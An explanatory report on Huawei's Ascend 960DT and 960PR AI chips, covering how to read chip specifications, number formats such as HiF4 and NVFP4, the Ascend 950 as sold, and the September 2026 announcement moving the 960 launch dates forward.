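# Huawei's Ascend 960DT and 960PR AI Chips: 2027 Launch Dates, Specifications and Comparison with Nvidia

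## What an AI chip does and how to read its specifications

The Ascend 960 is an artificial intelligence (AI) processor that the Chinese technology company Huawei plans to sell from 2027. Reuters' *China's Huawei Sets 2027 Launch For New AI Chips* (2026) reports that it will come as two chips, the 960DT in the first quarter and the 960PR in the third. The announcement, on 17 September 2026, drew attention because Huawei wants to replace the American company Nvidia as China's main supplier of AI chips and to compete with it abroad. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) discusses this ambition in the context of US export controls.

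Huawei began as a maker of telephone-network equipment and now also sells smartphones, cloud services and computing hardware. It calls its AI processors neural processing units (NPUs), and they do the same job as Nvidia's data-center GPUs. Eric Xu (2025), one of the company's rotating chairmen, traced the Ascend line to the Ascend 310 in 2018 and the Ascend 910 in 2019 in his keynote speech *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*. A later version, the 910C, made the line widely known in 2025. The Ascend 950 followed, and the 960 is next. Huawei plans to release one generation a year and double the computing power each time.

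US export controls limit what Huawei can build. The United States put the company on a trade blacklist in 2019, and in 2020 it extended the restriction to chips that foreign factories make with American technology. That cut Huawei off from Taiwan's TSMC, the world's leading foundry (a company that makes chips to other firms' designs). Huawei now depends mainly on SMIC, China's leading foundry. The controls also restrict sales to China of advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. According to the research group Epoch AI, this is why SMIC cannot pack transistors nearly as densely as TSMC. The group puts SMIC's best mass-production process at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, against roughly 224 million for the TSMC process behind Nvidia's newest GPUs. Since December 2024 the controls have also covered high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that AI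 chips need and that South Korean and American firms make best. Even so, a teardown of Huawei's 910C found TSMC silicon and Korean memory inside, and Epoch AI reports that Huawei stockpiled and smuggled large amounts of both.

### Inside the package

"Chip" can mean either a single piece of silicon, called a die, or the finished package with several dies in it. Huawei sells the package, and its specifications describe the package as a whole.

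The logic dies do the arithmetic. Their speed depends on how many arithmetic units they hold, how fast those units run and how well the rest of the chip supplies them with data. A single die can cover only about 850 square millimetres, so manufacturers who want more silicon in a package put several dies side by side. Nvidia's Blackwell GPU joins two large ones. Smaller dies have an advantage on an immature manufacturing process because each is less likely to contain a defect, so a larger share of the dies on each wafer works.

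The high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits next to the logic dies. It consists of ordinary memory dies stacked on top of one another, and Blackwell has eight such stacks. Logic and memory rest on an interposer, usually a thin piece of silicon with dense copper wiring, which carries thousands of short connections between them. A circuit board can carry far fewer, which is why HBM moves data much faster than the memory in a laptop. Capacity, in gigabytes, determines how large a model the chip can hold. Bandwidth, in terabytes per second (TB/s), measures how quickly the logic dies can read from memory or write to it. Cheaper memory can match HBM's capacity but have only a fraction of its bandwidth.

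The package also needs links to other chips, because the largest models do not fit on one. Engineers split these models across many processors, which must continually exchange intermediate results. Nvidia's protocol for this traffic is NVLink and Huawei's is UnifiedBus. Link bandwidth is usually several times smaller than memory bandwidth, and the two are easy to confuse because both are given in TB/s.

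### Number formats and what fewer bits cost

A language model consists of billions of numbers called weights. To run it, a chip multiplies the weights by other numbers, called activations, which represent the text the model is processing. Floating-point formats store each number as a sign, an exponent that sets its size and a mantissa that holds its digits. FP16 has 16 bits, with 5 for the exponent and 10 for the mantissa, which gives about three decimal digits of precision and a maximum value of 65,504. BF16, the usual reference in accuracy tests, also has 16 bits but uses more of them for the exponent. The common version of FP8 has 4 exponent bits and 3 mantissa bits, and its maximum value is 448. FP4 has 2 exponent bits and 1 mantissa bit, so it can represent only the magnitudes 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6.

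Designers accept this loss of precision because halving the bits in each number halves the memory a model needs and the data the chip must move, and because smaller multipliers leave room for more of them. Xu's figures for the Ascend 950 show a typical doubling in speed, from 1 PFLOPS (10^15 floating-point operations per second) in FP8 to 2 PFLOPS in FP4, so a PFLOPS figure means little without its number format.

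Used alone, FP4 would ruin most models. For example, weights of 0.011, −0.024, 0.006 and 0.048 would all round to zero because they are far below 0.5, the smallest non-zero magnitude FP4 can represent. Block scaling solves this by storing one extra number, a scale, for each group of values. With a scale of 1/128, the chip stores the four weights as 1.5, −3, 1 and 6. Multiplying these by the scale gives about 0.012, −0.023, 0.008 and 0.047.

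The method loses accuracy when one value in the block is much larger than the rest. If a weight of 0.8 is added to the example, the scale must rise to 1/8 to fit it. The three smallest weights then round to zero, and 0.048 becomes 0.063. Such outliers are common in language models, especially among activations, and the competing 4-bit formats differ mainly in how they limit the resulting error.

MXFP4, an open industry standard, groups 32 values under one 8-bit scale, which must be a power of two, and uses 4.25 bits per value. Nvidia's own format, NVFP4, uses blocks of 16, so an outlier reduces the precision of fewer neighbouring values. Its block scales can also fall between powers of two, and a further scale applies to the whole array. NVFP4 uses slightly more than 4.5 bits per value. *ReSET* (2026), a paper on running reasoning models in NVFP4, compares the two layouts in a table.

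Huawei's format, HiF4, which it plans to support on the 960, takes larger blocks and divides them internally. As Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Inference*, explain, 64 values share an 8-bit base scale S. Each group of 8 values has a one-bit exponent a, and each group of 4 has another, b. A stored element x then stands for

S × 2^(a+b) × x,

where x runs from −1.75 to 1.75 in steps of 0.25. The scale data come to 8 + 8 + 16 = 32 bits per block, or half a bit per value, for a total of 4.5. Because a and b can each double the values in their group, a group with an outlier can stretch by up to four times while the others keep finer steps. In the example, if the weight of 0.8 falls in a different group of eight, −0.024 survives as about −0.027 and 0.048 comes back as 0.055. The two smallest weights still vanish.

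Luo and colleagues, who designed HiF4, converted matrices of normally distributed random numbers and found that the mean squared error was 1.32 times as large with NVFP4 as with HiF4, and 1.89 times as large with MXFP4. They also estimate that adding HiF4 to a multiplication unit requires about a third as much extra silicon as adding NVFP4. Random matrices are a favorable test, however, and Luo and colleagues warn that errors on real models may differ.

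The effect on a model's answers is a better guide. In *Unleashing Low-Bit Inference on Ascend NPUs*, also from Huawei, Zhao, Zhen and colleagues (2026) converted two trained models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Huawei's openPangu-7B, and measured how far their benchmark scores fell relative to BF16. At 8 bits, plain rounding lowered the average score by at most 0.3% on Qwen and 2.2% on openPangu. When both weights and activations were reduced to 4 bits, the choice of format made a large difference, as the table shows. The baseline, INT4, uses evenly spaced integers and no small blocks.

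| 4-bit format | Values per block | Bits per value | Loss on Qwen3-8B | Loss on openPangu-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INT4 | no small blocks | about 4 | 72.3% | 67.4% |
| MXFP4 | 32 | 4.25 | 10.2% | 8.6% |
| NVFP4 | 16 | slightly over 4.5 | 2.9% | 5.7% |
| HiF4 | 64 | 4.5 | 3.5% | 3.0% |

HiF4 clearly beats MXFP4 here, but NVFP4 did slightly better than HiF4 on Qwen, even in a study by Huawei's own staff. That weakens Xu's claim that HiF4 is more precise than every other FP4 format on the market.

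Researchers outside Huawei have also found that MXFP4 is the weaker format. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), which argues for Nvidia's format, reports that a model trained in MXFP4 needed 36% more text to match one trained in NVFP4. The gap is also hard to close in software. *MXFP4 for LLM Inference* (2026) added an NVFP4-style overall scale to MXFP4, and average accuracy generally fell. So two chips with the same listed FP4 speed may differ in how much useful work they do if one reaches that speed in MXFP4 and the other in a more accurate format.

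### Prefill, decode, training and recommendation

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It answers a prompt in two stages that make very different demands on a chip.

In prefill, the model processes all the prompt's tokens together. The chip reads each weight from memory once and multiplies it by the activations of every token, perhaps thousands, so the arithmetic takes much longer than the reading. Prompts have grown as people give models long documents and use them as agents, so producing the first token of an answer takes more and more computing, as Xu pointed out.

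In decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time. Each new token depends on the previous one, so the chip must read the weights again for every token, and it does very little arithmetic with each weight. It must also read the KV cache, a store of intermediate results from all the earlier tokens, which grows with the length of the conversation. Memory bandwidth therefore usually limits decode speed. An operator can get more tokens from each reading of the weights by serving many users at once, but this doesn't reduce the KV cache reads for each user, because every user has a separate cache.

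Training adjusts the weights by running the model over huge amounts of text and correcting its errors. Like prefill, it processes many tokens together in large multiplications. But each chip must also keep intermediate results for the correction step, and all the chips in a cluster must repeatedly combine their corrections. Xu therefore grouped training with decode, as work that needs high bandwidth to memory and between chips.

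Recommendation systems choose which products, videos or posts to show a user. Older ones spend much of their time looking up entries in enormous tables of users and items, which puts heavy demands on memory. Xu described a shift towards generative systems, which work more like language models, and said that recommendation, like prefill, needs a lot of computing power but less memory bandwidth. The newer systems still use the tables, but Huawei proposes to keep them in a memory pool that many processors share, so that each chip needs less fast memory of its own.

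Huawei's chip suffixes follow this grouping, with PR standing for prefill and recommendation and DT for decode and training. An operator who separates the two stages of inference (running a trained model) can do prefill on chips with cheap memory and save the HBM for decode.

### Arithmetic intensity

One ratio makes these differences measurable. The arithmetic intensity of a task is the number of operations it performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. A chip has a corresponding ratio, its peak operations per second divided by its memory bandwidth in bytes per second. When the task's figure is below the chip's, memory sets the pace; when it is above, computing speed does. In a formula:

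attainable speed = the smaller of (peak speed) and (arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth).

A hypothetical small chip has a peak of 100 TFLOPS in FP8 (10^14 operations per second) and a memory bandwidth of 1 TB/s (10^12 bytes per second), a ratio of 100 operations per byte. It runs a model with 10 billion weights, which take up 10 GB at one byte each.

In decode for a single user, the chip uses each weight for one multiplication and one addition, so the intensity is 2 operations per byte. Reading the weights takes 10 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes only 0.2 milliseconds. The chip can therefore generate at most 100 tokens per second, which uses 2 TFLOPS, or 2% of its peak. With 50 users, the intensity rises to 100 and the arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights, if we ignore the KV cache. Prefill of a 1,000-token prompt has an intensity of about 2,000, so the arithmetic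 takes 200 milliseconds, while reading the weights still takes 10.

Doubling the chip's peak speed without changing its memory halves prefill time but doesn't make the answer appear any faster for a single user. If the memory bandwidth doubles instead, the answer appears twice as fast, with almost no gain in prefill. Storing the weights in MXFP4 also speeds up decode, even without faster arithmetic, because it shrinks the model to 5.3 GB and raises the limit from 100 to about 188 tokens per second.

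### Traps in specification sheets

The speed on a specification sheet is a peak, the rate at which the chip would compute if every arithmetic unit were always busy. Real workloads run slower because of memory, software and time spent waiting for other chips. Model FLOPS utilization, or MFU, is the share of peak speed that goes into a model's useful arithmetic. At the September 2026 launch, Huawei said communication took more than 40% of training time in clusters of conventional servers, according to *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (2026), a report by the Chinese business outlet 财经网. If none of that communication overlaps with computing, MFU cannot reach 60% however good the chip is. Huawei had a reason to stress the problem because it was selling a remedy, but the effect is well known. Many comparisons ignore it. Epoch AI, for example, uses peak specifications to convert computing power into H100-equivalents,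 the equivalent number of Nvidia's 2022 H100 chips. It adds that Huawei's real performance is probably lower than this measure implies, because CANN, the software for programming Ascend chips, is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA.

Recent Nvidia GPUs can double their peak speed by skipping half of the multiplications when two in every four neighbouring weights are zero, and Nvidia often advertises this "sparse" figure. For the main version of the H100, it gives 3,958 TFLOPS in FP8 with sparsity, which is 1,979 without it. Most models do not have this pattern of zeros unless their developers deliberately create it, so the lower, "dense" figure is the one to compare. Epoch AI's judgement that an Ascend 950, at 1 PFLOPS, has roughly half the FP8 speed of an H100 is based on the dense figure, and the chip would seem to have only a quarter of the H100's speed if the sparse figure were used.

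Manufacturers may state a link's bandwidth for one direction or for both combined. Xu said the Ascend 950 has an interconnect bandwidth of 2 TB/s. The chip has 72 lanes that each carry 112 gigabits per second, or about 1 TB/s in total each way, so Huawei's figure is the sum of both directions. Nvidia counts NVLink bandwidth the same way. Makers of network equipment usually state bandwidth in one direction and in bits, so an "800G" optical module carries 800 gigabits, or 100 gigabytes, per second each way. Ten such modules match the links of one Ascend 950, but a reader who mistook 2 TB/s for a one-way figure would calculate twenty.

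## The first plan for the Ascend 960 and the chip before it, September 2025 to August 2026

Huawei first gave a date for the Ascend 960 on 18 September 2025, at its annual Huawei Connect conference in Shanghai. In the keynote, Xu said the 950PR would come in the first quarter of 2026, the 950DT in the fourth quarter of that year, the 960 in the fourth quarter of 2027 and the 970 a year later. Only the 950 was planned in two versions. Xu said the 960 would improve both training and inference.

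Xu said the Ascend 960 would have twice the 950's computing power, memory capacity, memory bandwidth and number of interconnect ports, with 2 PFLOPS in FP8 and 4 PFLOPS in FP4. He gave no memory figures in the speech, but Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* and Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* both list them. The table compares the plan with the 910C, Huawei's best chip at the time.

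| Chip | Planned date | FP8 | FP4 | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Link bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910C | on sale in 2025 | not supported | not supported | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | 0.8 TB/s |
| 950PR | Q1 2026 | 1 PFLOPS | 2 PFLOPS | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 2 TB/s |
| 950DT | Q4 2026 | 1 PFLOPS | 2 PFLOPS | 144 GB | 4 TB/s | 2 TB/s |
| 960 | Q4 2027 | 2 PFLOPS | 4 PFLOPS | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s | 2.2 TB/s |
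| 970 | Q4 2028 | 4 PFLOPS | 8 PFLOPS | 288 GB | 14.4 TB/s | 4 TB/s |

Xu said in the speech that the Atlas 960 SuperPoD, the largest single system Huawei then planned to build from the 960, would connect 15,488 of the chips and have 4,460 TB of memory and 34 PB/s of interconnect bandwidth. That works out to 288 GB and 2.2 TB/s per chip, which matches the table. The speech included no similar totals for checking the table's 9.6 TB/s figure.

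The planned memory bandwidth is 2.4 times that of the 950DT, but link bandwidth rises by only a tenth. If the number of ports doubles, each port must carry just over half as much as before. Tom's Hardware took the low link figure as a sign that Huawei would not simply put two 950s in one package, since that would have provided 4 TB/s of link bandwidth.

The 960 in the first plan had more memory bandwidth relative to its computing speed than either 950 chip. At FP8, the 950PR can perform 625 operations for each byte it reads, the 950DT 250, and the planned 960 about 208. By Huawei's naming system, the planned 960 was therefore a DT chip. Tom's Hardware thought it reasonable to assume that it would use the same type of memory as the 950DT, though Huawei had not confirmed this.

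### How analysts read the plan

Early coverage focused on the size of the systems. Fortune (2025) described them as a way for Huawei to keep up with Nvidia by connecting many weaker chips. Xu had similarly said on stage that Huawei, without access to advanced processes, had decided to look for breakthroughs in connecting chips. Tom's Hardware described a change of strategy from improving each chip to building larger systems, and warned that it would move much of the difficulty into software. A job that fits on a few racks of Nvidia GPUs might have to run across thousands of Huawei's processors, and programmers would have to divide the work, keep it synchronized and deal with failures.

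Other analysts looked at the individual chips and noticed that the first new ones on the roadmap were weaker than Huawei's best existing chip. *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, published by ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on Chinese technology, said that Huawei would not make a chip better than its current best until the end of 2027. In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), a report for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Chris McGuire used the roadmap to argue that Huawei could not catch up. According to Tom's Hardware, the report also said that both 950 chips have lower "total processing performance" than the 910C.

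That phrase comes from US export rules and means a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in the format, so a chip doesn't score higher just for using shorter numbers. The 910C reaches about 800 TFLOPS in FP16, which gives 800 × 16 = 12,800. The 950 reaches 1,000 TFLOPS in FP8, which gives 1,000 × 8 = 8,000, more than a third lower, and its FP4 figure gives the same result.

The 910C supports neither FP8 nor FP4, so a model that runs well at 8 or 4 bits can gain from moving to the 950. But a developer who trains in FP16 or BF16 would get less computing speed, because the 950DTs in the systems that Huawei now lists run at roughly 425 to 490 TFLOPS in those formats, compared with 800 for the 910C.

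The 960's target is 16,000 on the same scale, which made it the first chip on the roadmap meant to beat the 910C outright. Under the first plan, customers would have waited for it until the last quarter of 2027. Bringing it forward therefore matters more than bringing forward an ordinary yearly upgrade.

Huawei could achieve the doublings by packing transistors more densely, making dies larger or putting more dies in each package. Epoch AI puts the 950 and the 960 on the same SMIC process, N+3, which rules out most of the gain from density. It expects the 970 to move to N+4, which would add only about 20%. Nearly all of the planned fourfold increase from 950 to 970 would then have to come from more silicon in each package. Epoch AI calls this a packaging roadmap, and its success would depend on the firms that assemble the chips as much as on SMIC. Better circuit design can also raise speed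 without more silicon, but it is unlikely to provide a doubling on its own.

### One compute die, two memories

The 950 is the closest guide to the 960, because it is the first chip in the new line and Huawei has begun to sell it. Both versions use the same compute die. Huawei's architecture white paper describes a package with two of these compute dies and two input/output dies. Together, the compute dies have 36 processing cores, each with one matrix unit for large multiplications and two vector units for most other calculations.

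Xu said Huawei had given more of the chip to vector work and changed how programmers can use the vector units. Earlier Ascends applied one instruction to a whole block of data at a time, which is called SIMD. The 950 adds SIMT, which Nvidia's GPUs also use. In SIMT, many small threads run the same program on different data and can read from scattered addresses. Huawei also cut the smallest unit of memory access from 512 bytes to 128. If a recommendation system looked up 128-byte entries all over a huge table, the old chip would fetch four times as much data as it needed.

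Only part of the 950's instruction set is new, although Tom's Hardware called it all-new. *CANNBot-CAKE* (2026), a paper on using AI agents to write low-level code for Ascend chips, found that the matrix side of the 950 shares its basic operations with the older 910B, and that the new programming paths are on the vector side. Existing code for matrix multiplication should therefore carry over more easily than code for irregular work, which has to be rewritten to benefit from the new paths.

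The 950's compute dies are also much smaller than the 910C's. Epoch AI estimates that the 910C had two dies of about 665 square millimetres each and that the 950 has two of about 400, or 40% less compute silicon. It infers that Huawei shrank the dies to improve yield, the share of dies that work, because the 950 relies much more on SMIC than the 910C did. Huawei has not confirmed this.

A simple model shows how strong the effect can be. If defects fall at random on a wafer, the share of dies without any is

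yield = e^(−D × A),

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die. SMIC does not publish D, so take 0.2 purely for illustration. About 26% of the 665 mm² dies would then be free of defects, against 45% of the 400 mm² dies. A standard 300 mm wafer has room for about 106 of the large dies or 177 of the small ones, if we ignore the waste at the edges. That leaves 28 good large dies or 79 good small ones, enough for 14 or 40 two-die packages. Huawei would give up 40% of the silicon in each chip and get nearly three times as many chips.

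By the same calculation, doubling the computing power for the 960 would take about 1,600 mm² of silicon without a denser process or a more efficient design. If that were split into two 800 mm² dies, each would be close to the largest size that can be printed, and a wafer would yield about 9 packages under the same assumption. With four dies of the 950's size in each package, a wafer would yield about 20. But joining four dies is harder than joining two, and as Epoch AI notes, a failure during assembly wastes everything already in the package.

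The two versions of the 950 differ in their memory. The 950PR has 128 GB of HiBL 1.0, with a bandwidth of 1.6 TB/s, and the 950DT has 144 GB of HiZQ 2.0, at 4 TB/s. Xu described both as Huawei's own HBM and presented HiBL as the cheaper kind, for customers whose work does not need the higher bandwidth.

Suppose each chip runs at its announced speed on a model with 80 billion FP8 weights, which take up 80 GB. Prefill for a 4,000-token prompt requires about 640 trillion operations, so it takes at least 0.64 seconds on either chip. In decode, a single user gets at most 20 tokens per second from the 950PR and 50 from the 950DT.

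Epoch AI doubts that HiBL is HBM, because the memory modules in a purported photograph of the 950PR seem to sit too far from the compute dies for HBM, and because the bandwidth is half that of the 910C for the same capacity. It thinks the memory is probably closer to LPDDR, the kind used in phones and laptops, but could be a custom design between LPDDR and HBM. CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer, could make plenty of LPDDR in early 2026 but very little HBM. On this account, Huawei designed the 950PR around the memory it could get and saved the HBM for the 950DT, which it scheduled for later in the year, when CXMT expected to make more HBM.

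The timing and the bandwidth both fit an HBM shortage. The photograph is weaker evidence because nobody has confirmed that it is genuine. A shortage would not rule out Xu's explanation, because Huawei would have had a reason to make a cheaper chip for prefill even if HBM were plentiful. The two accounts differ on whether Huawei would still sell a PR chip once it had enough HBM.

### The 950 as sold

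Huawei met the first date in its plan with eleven days to spare, launching the Atlas 350, an accelerator card with a 950PR on it, at a partner conference in Shenzhen on 20 March 2026. TrendForce's *Huawei Debuts Atlas 350 on Ascend 950PR with In-house HBM* (2026) identified it as the first product of the three-year roadmap. The card plugs into an ordinary server and draws less than 600 watts.

The Atlas 350 is slower than the chip Xu had announced, reaching 1,561 TFLOPS in FP4, 22% below the promised 2 PFLOPS. It also has less memory and bandwidth, with 112 GB at 1.4 TB/s instead of the 128 GB at 1.6 TB/s on the roadmap. Even the fastest 950PR in Huawei's white paper reaches only 1,784 TFLOPS. Only the top version of the 950DT, at 2,007 TFLOPS, reaches the announced speed.

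The figures differ only because Huawei has switched off some cores in two of the chips. The top 950DT uses all 36 cores, the better 950PR uses 32, and the chip on the Atlas 350 uses 28. Dividing each figure by the number of active cores gives about 55.8 TFLOPS per core in every case, so all three chips appear to run at the same speed.

Chip makers routinely do this so they can sell a die with a defect in one core instead of throwing it away. The yield model above is too pessimistic here because it counts every flawed die as lost. Huawei has done it before. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that the 910B had fewer active cores than the original 910, and named poor yields or limited capacity at SMIC as the likely reasons. Yield is probably the reason again, though a company may also disable working cores to offer a cheaper model.

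Huawei has also listed two systems that, judging by their total performance, use different versions of the 950DT. It rates the Atlas 650E, a server with eight of the chips, at 12.48 PFLOPS in FP4, or 1.56 per chip, which matches the 28-core version. It rates one cabinet of the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which holds 64 chips, at 114.1 PFLOPS, or about 1.78 per chip, which matches the 32-core version.

| Version of the 950 | Active cores | FP8 (TFLOPS) | FP4 (TFLOPS) | Memory |
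|---|---|---|---|---|
| As announced, PR | – | 1,000 | 2,000 | 128 GB at 1.6 TB/s |
| Top 950PR | 32 | 919 | 1,784 | 128 GB at 1.6 TB/s |
| 950PR on the Atlas 350 | 28 | 804 | 1,561 | 112 GB at 1.4 TB/s |
| As announced, DT | – | 1,000 | 2,000 | 144 GB at 4 TB/s |
| Top 950DT | 36 | 1,034 | 2,007 | 144 GB at 4 TB/s |
| 950DT in the Atlas 950 SuperPoD | 32 (inferred) | about 919 | about 1,783 | 96 GB at 4 TB/s |
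| 950DT in the Atlas 650E | 28 (inferred) | about 804 | about 1,560 | 96 GB at 4 TB/s |

The full 950DT appears in the white paper, but neither of these systems contains it. Both also have 96 GB of memory per chip, a third less than Xu announced. The bandwidth is still 4 TB/s, which would be consistent with the same number of memory stacks but fewer layers in each. During decode, the chip can therefore generate output as fast as promised, but it has less room for the model and users' KV caches. With the 80 GB model from the example, the announced chip would have 64 GB left and the 96 GB version only 16 GB.

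Huawei lists the SuperPoD with 64 or 1,024 chips, fewer than the maximum of 8,192 that Xu announced. Epoch AI describes the full design as eight groups of 1,024, so the listed system may be a building block for the larger one. Each chip's links carry 1.68 TB/s in the listed system, compared with 2 TB/s in the roadmap. The lower figure is exactly what 15 of the chip's 18 ports would provide, and Huawei may need the other three to connect host processors and outside networks.

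Even after the product launched, a report that TrendForce relayed from EE Times China repeated the announced figure of up to 2 PFLOPS in FP4 for the 950PR on the Atlas 350, though it gave the card's actual memory figures. Huawei advertised the card as 2.87 times as fast as the H20, a cut-down chip that Nvidia designed for China. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* (2026) applied that ratio to FP4, but the H20 has no FP4 arithmetic units. The ratio fits FP16, in which the Atlas 350 reaches 425 TFLOPS and the H20 reaches 148.

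This record suggests that 4 PFLOPS is the speed of the best version of the 960. If Huawei disabled the same share of cores and cut memory by the same proportion as in the 950s it lists, the 960s in its products would reach 3.1 to 3.6 PFLOPS and have 192 GB of memory instead of 288 GB. Better yields could make both reductions unnecessary. Huawei presented its roadmap again at ISCAS 2026, an engineering conference, and Epoch AI's analysis of that presentation still lists the Atlas 960 SuperPoD for the fourth quarter of 2027.

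### Measurements from outside Huawei

The speeds in the table are all theoretical peaks, and there is very little independent evidence of how much of that speed a real model can use. Spheron (2026), a company that rents out GPUs, noted that as of June 2026 Huawei had not submitted the 950 to MLPerf, the industry's standard set of speed tests, and that independent results were scarce.

Some of the estimates that have filled the gap are poor. Spheron estimated that the Atlas 350 would generate about 200 tokens per second for a single user of Llama 3.3 70B in FP8, by scaling Nvidia H200 results by the ratio of the two chips' memory bandwidths. The chip must read the model's 70 billion weights, about 70 GB, for each token, so at 1.4 TB/s one Atlas 350 can generate only about 20 tokens per second. The estimate could hold only for a group of ten or more cards, or with a technique that produces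 several tokens from each reading of the weights.

*ReWY* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), from Tianjin University, is the most detailed outside work on the chip itself. Its code ran on a 950DT with 96 GB of memory. The paper studies delta-rule attention, which several recent Chinese language models use in most of their layers because it replaces the growing KV cache with a fixed-size memory. Training includes a backward pass, which works back through each layer to calculate how to correct the weights. *ReWY* rearranges the algebra of this pass so that one part needs three matrix multiplications instead of seven, and makes further savings elsewhere.

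On the 950DT, Zhang and colleagues' versions of four such layer designs ran between 1.09 and 2.89 times as fast as the existing code on the same chip. Because these ratios compare new software with old, they don't show how many operations per second the 950DT achieved or how it compares with an Nvidia GPU. They timed a complete model on the 910C but not on the 950DT.

To get the old code to run, Zhang and colleagues had to shrink some blocks of data to fit the on-chip buffer. Some of the original routines produced errors in the gradients, the corrections that training depends on, and the errors changed when the same calculation was repeated. Restructuring the loops in those routines removed the problem, but the team could not determine what in the compiler had caused it. Such faults can spoil a training run without stopping it, so a buyer would want to know how common they are.

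The closest independent figure for sustained arithmetic speed is for the previous chip, the 910C. *Ascend to Science* (2026), a study of Ascend chips in scientific computing, measured about 324 TFLOPS on it when multiplying large FP16 matrices. That is 40% of the whole package's 800 TFLOPS peak. But the 910C contains two compute dies, and software may treat each as a separate device, which would explain why Zhang and colleagues list their 910C with 64 GB of memory, half of what the package holds. If the measurement covers only one die, with a peak of 400 TFLOPS, the die reached 81% of its peak.

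The second reading is more likely, and 81% would be a respectable result. But large matrix multiplications are the easiest work for such a chip, and the same study found that operations limited by memory or the vector units behave very differently. The 950's matrix units keep the same basic operations, so they may do about as well. Huawei changed the vector units most, and no one outside the company has yet published a comparable measurement of them.

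## The announcement of 17 September 2026 and the new dates

Huawei announced new dates for the 960 at the next Huawei Connect, which opened in Shanghai on 17 September 2026. Wang Tao (David Wang in English), who like Xu is one of the company's rotating chairmen, said in his keynote that development of the chip was ahead of expectations and that performance would double. According to DoNews' *华为汪涛全联接大会2026演讲* (2026), a Chinese account of the speech that is apparently Huawei's own press release, the 960DT will be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned, and the 960PR in the third quarter, one quarter earlier.

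Only the 960DT is due in early 2027. A customer who wants the 960PR for prefill will have to wait until at least July. The difference is easy to miss because headlines tend to drop the suffixes. For example, the headline of *华为“韬定律”新进展* (腾讯科技, 2026), from Tencent's technology news desk, has "nine months early" and just "Ascend 960", although the text gives both dates. On 6 December, *Huawei Ascend 960DT e 980* (Violante, 2026) still gave the first quarter for the 960DT.

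The table compares the two plans. It includes the SuperPoDs because *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达* (李, 2026), a report from the conference for the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi, gives separate sale dates for an air-cooled and a liquid-cooled version.

| Product | Plan of September 2025 | Plan of September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 960DT | Q4 2027, as the 960 | Q1 2027 | three quarters earlier |
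| 960PR | Q4 2027, as the 960 | Q3 2027 | one quarter earlier |
| 960 SuperPoD, air-cooled | Q4 2027 | Q2 2027 | two quarters earlier |
| 960 SuperPoD, liquid-cooled | Q4 2027 | Q3 2027 | one quarter earlier |
| 970 | Q4 2028 | 2028 | quarter no longer given |
| 980 | not on the roadmap | 2029 | new |

### Nine months or half a year

News outlets disagreed about how much earlier the chips would launch. *Huawei aims to deliver faster AI chips, faster* (Cooter, 2026) used Huawei's figures of nine months for the 960DT and three for the 960PR. According to the Japanese news site Gigazine, TechCrunch put the gain for the 960DT at half a year because it understood that the chip had been due in the third quarter of 2027.

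Huawei's count is correct. Xu's roadmap put the 960 in the fourth quarter of 2027, and 腾讯科技 gives the same original date for the whole 960 series. CGTN (2025), the English-language arm of China's state broadcaster, and the trade publication Converge Digest both reported the same quarter for the SuperPoD. TechCrunch may have taken the third quarter from the 960PR's new date, which is half a year after the 960DT's, but this is a guess.

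Nine months is the middle of a range, because each date is given only as a quarter. If completion of the 960DT moves from 1 October 2027 to 31 March 2027, the gain is six months. If it moves from 31 December to 1 January 2027, the gain is twelve. For the 960PR, the range is one day to six months.

The 960PR is better understood as an addition to the plan than as a chip arriving "one quarter early", since the 2025 roadmap did not include it. The roadmap had a single 960, whose memory made it effectively a DT chip, and Huawei has moved that product forward by three quarters. The 960PR's announced FP4 speed of 8 PFLOPS is twice what the roadmap gave for the 960, so Shilov (2026), in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*, described it as double the expected figure.

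### What "ready" leaves open

The Chinese word used with both dates is 就绪, which means "ready" or "in place". English-language journalists used more definite words. Reuters wrote that Huawei would "launch" the chips, and Cooter wrote that it would "release" the 960DT. Thompson (2026), in *China's AI superchip set to reshape the 'arms race'*, took the first quarter to mean as early as January. January is only the earliest possible month, and Huawei launched the 950PR, which was also due in a first quarter, on 20 March.

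A company could call a chip ready at any of several stages. The designers send the finished layout to the foundry, test the first working dies, give samples to selected customers, fix any problems found in testing and order production in volume. Wafers take months to make, and another firm may then have to assemble the packages. A year can easily pass between the first working chip and plentiful supply.

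The SuperPoD dates help narrow down what "ready" means. Huawei cannot start selling an air-cooled system in the second quarter without finished 960DTs to put in it, so "ready" has to mean more than a working prototype. It probably doesn't mean volume supply either, judging by what Xu told journalists about the previous chip on the day of the keynote. LiveNews.co.nz's *Huawei Pioneers a New Computing Architecture for the AI Era* (2026) reproduces Huawei's summary of his answers. He said that SuperPoDs with the 950DT were still being tested and that large-scale supply would start at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. He expected a lot of AI training to run on them from 2027.

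Huawei probably expects to have production-quality 960DTs by the end of March 2027 for its own systems and a few early customers, with larger numbers to follow during the year. If it could supply the 960DT in volume in the first quarter, it would be replacing the 950DT just as supplies of the older chip increased, and Xu would have had little reason to recommend the 950DT for the year ahead.

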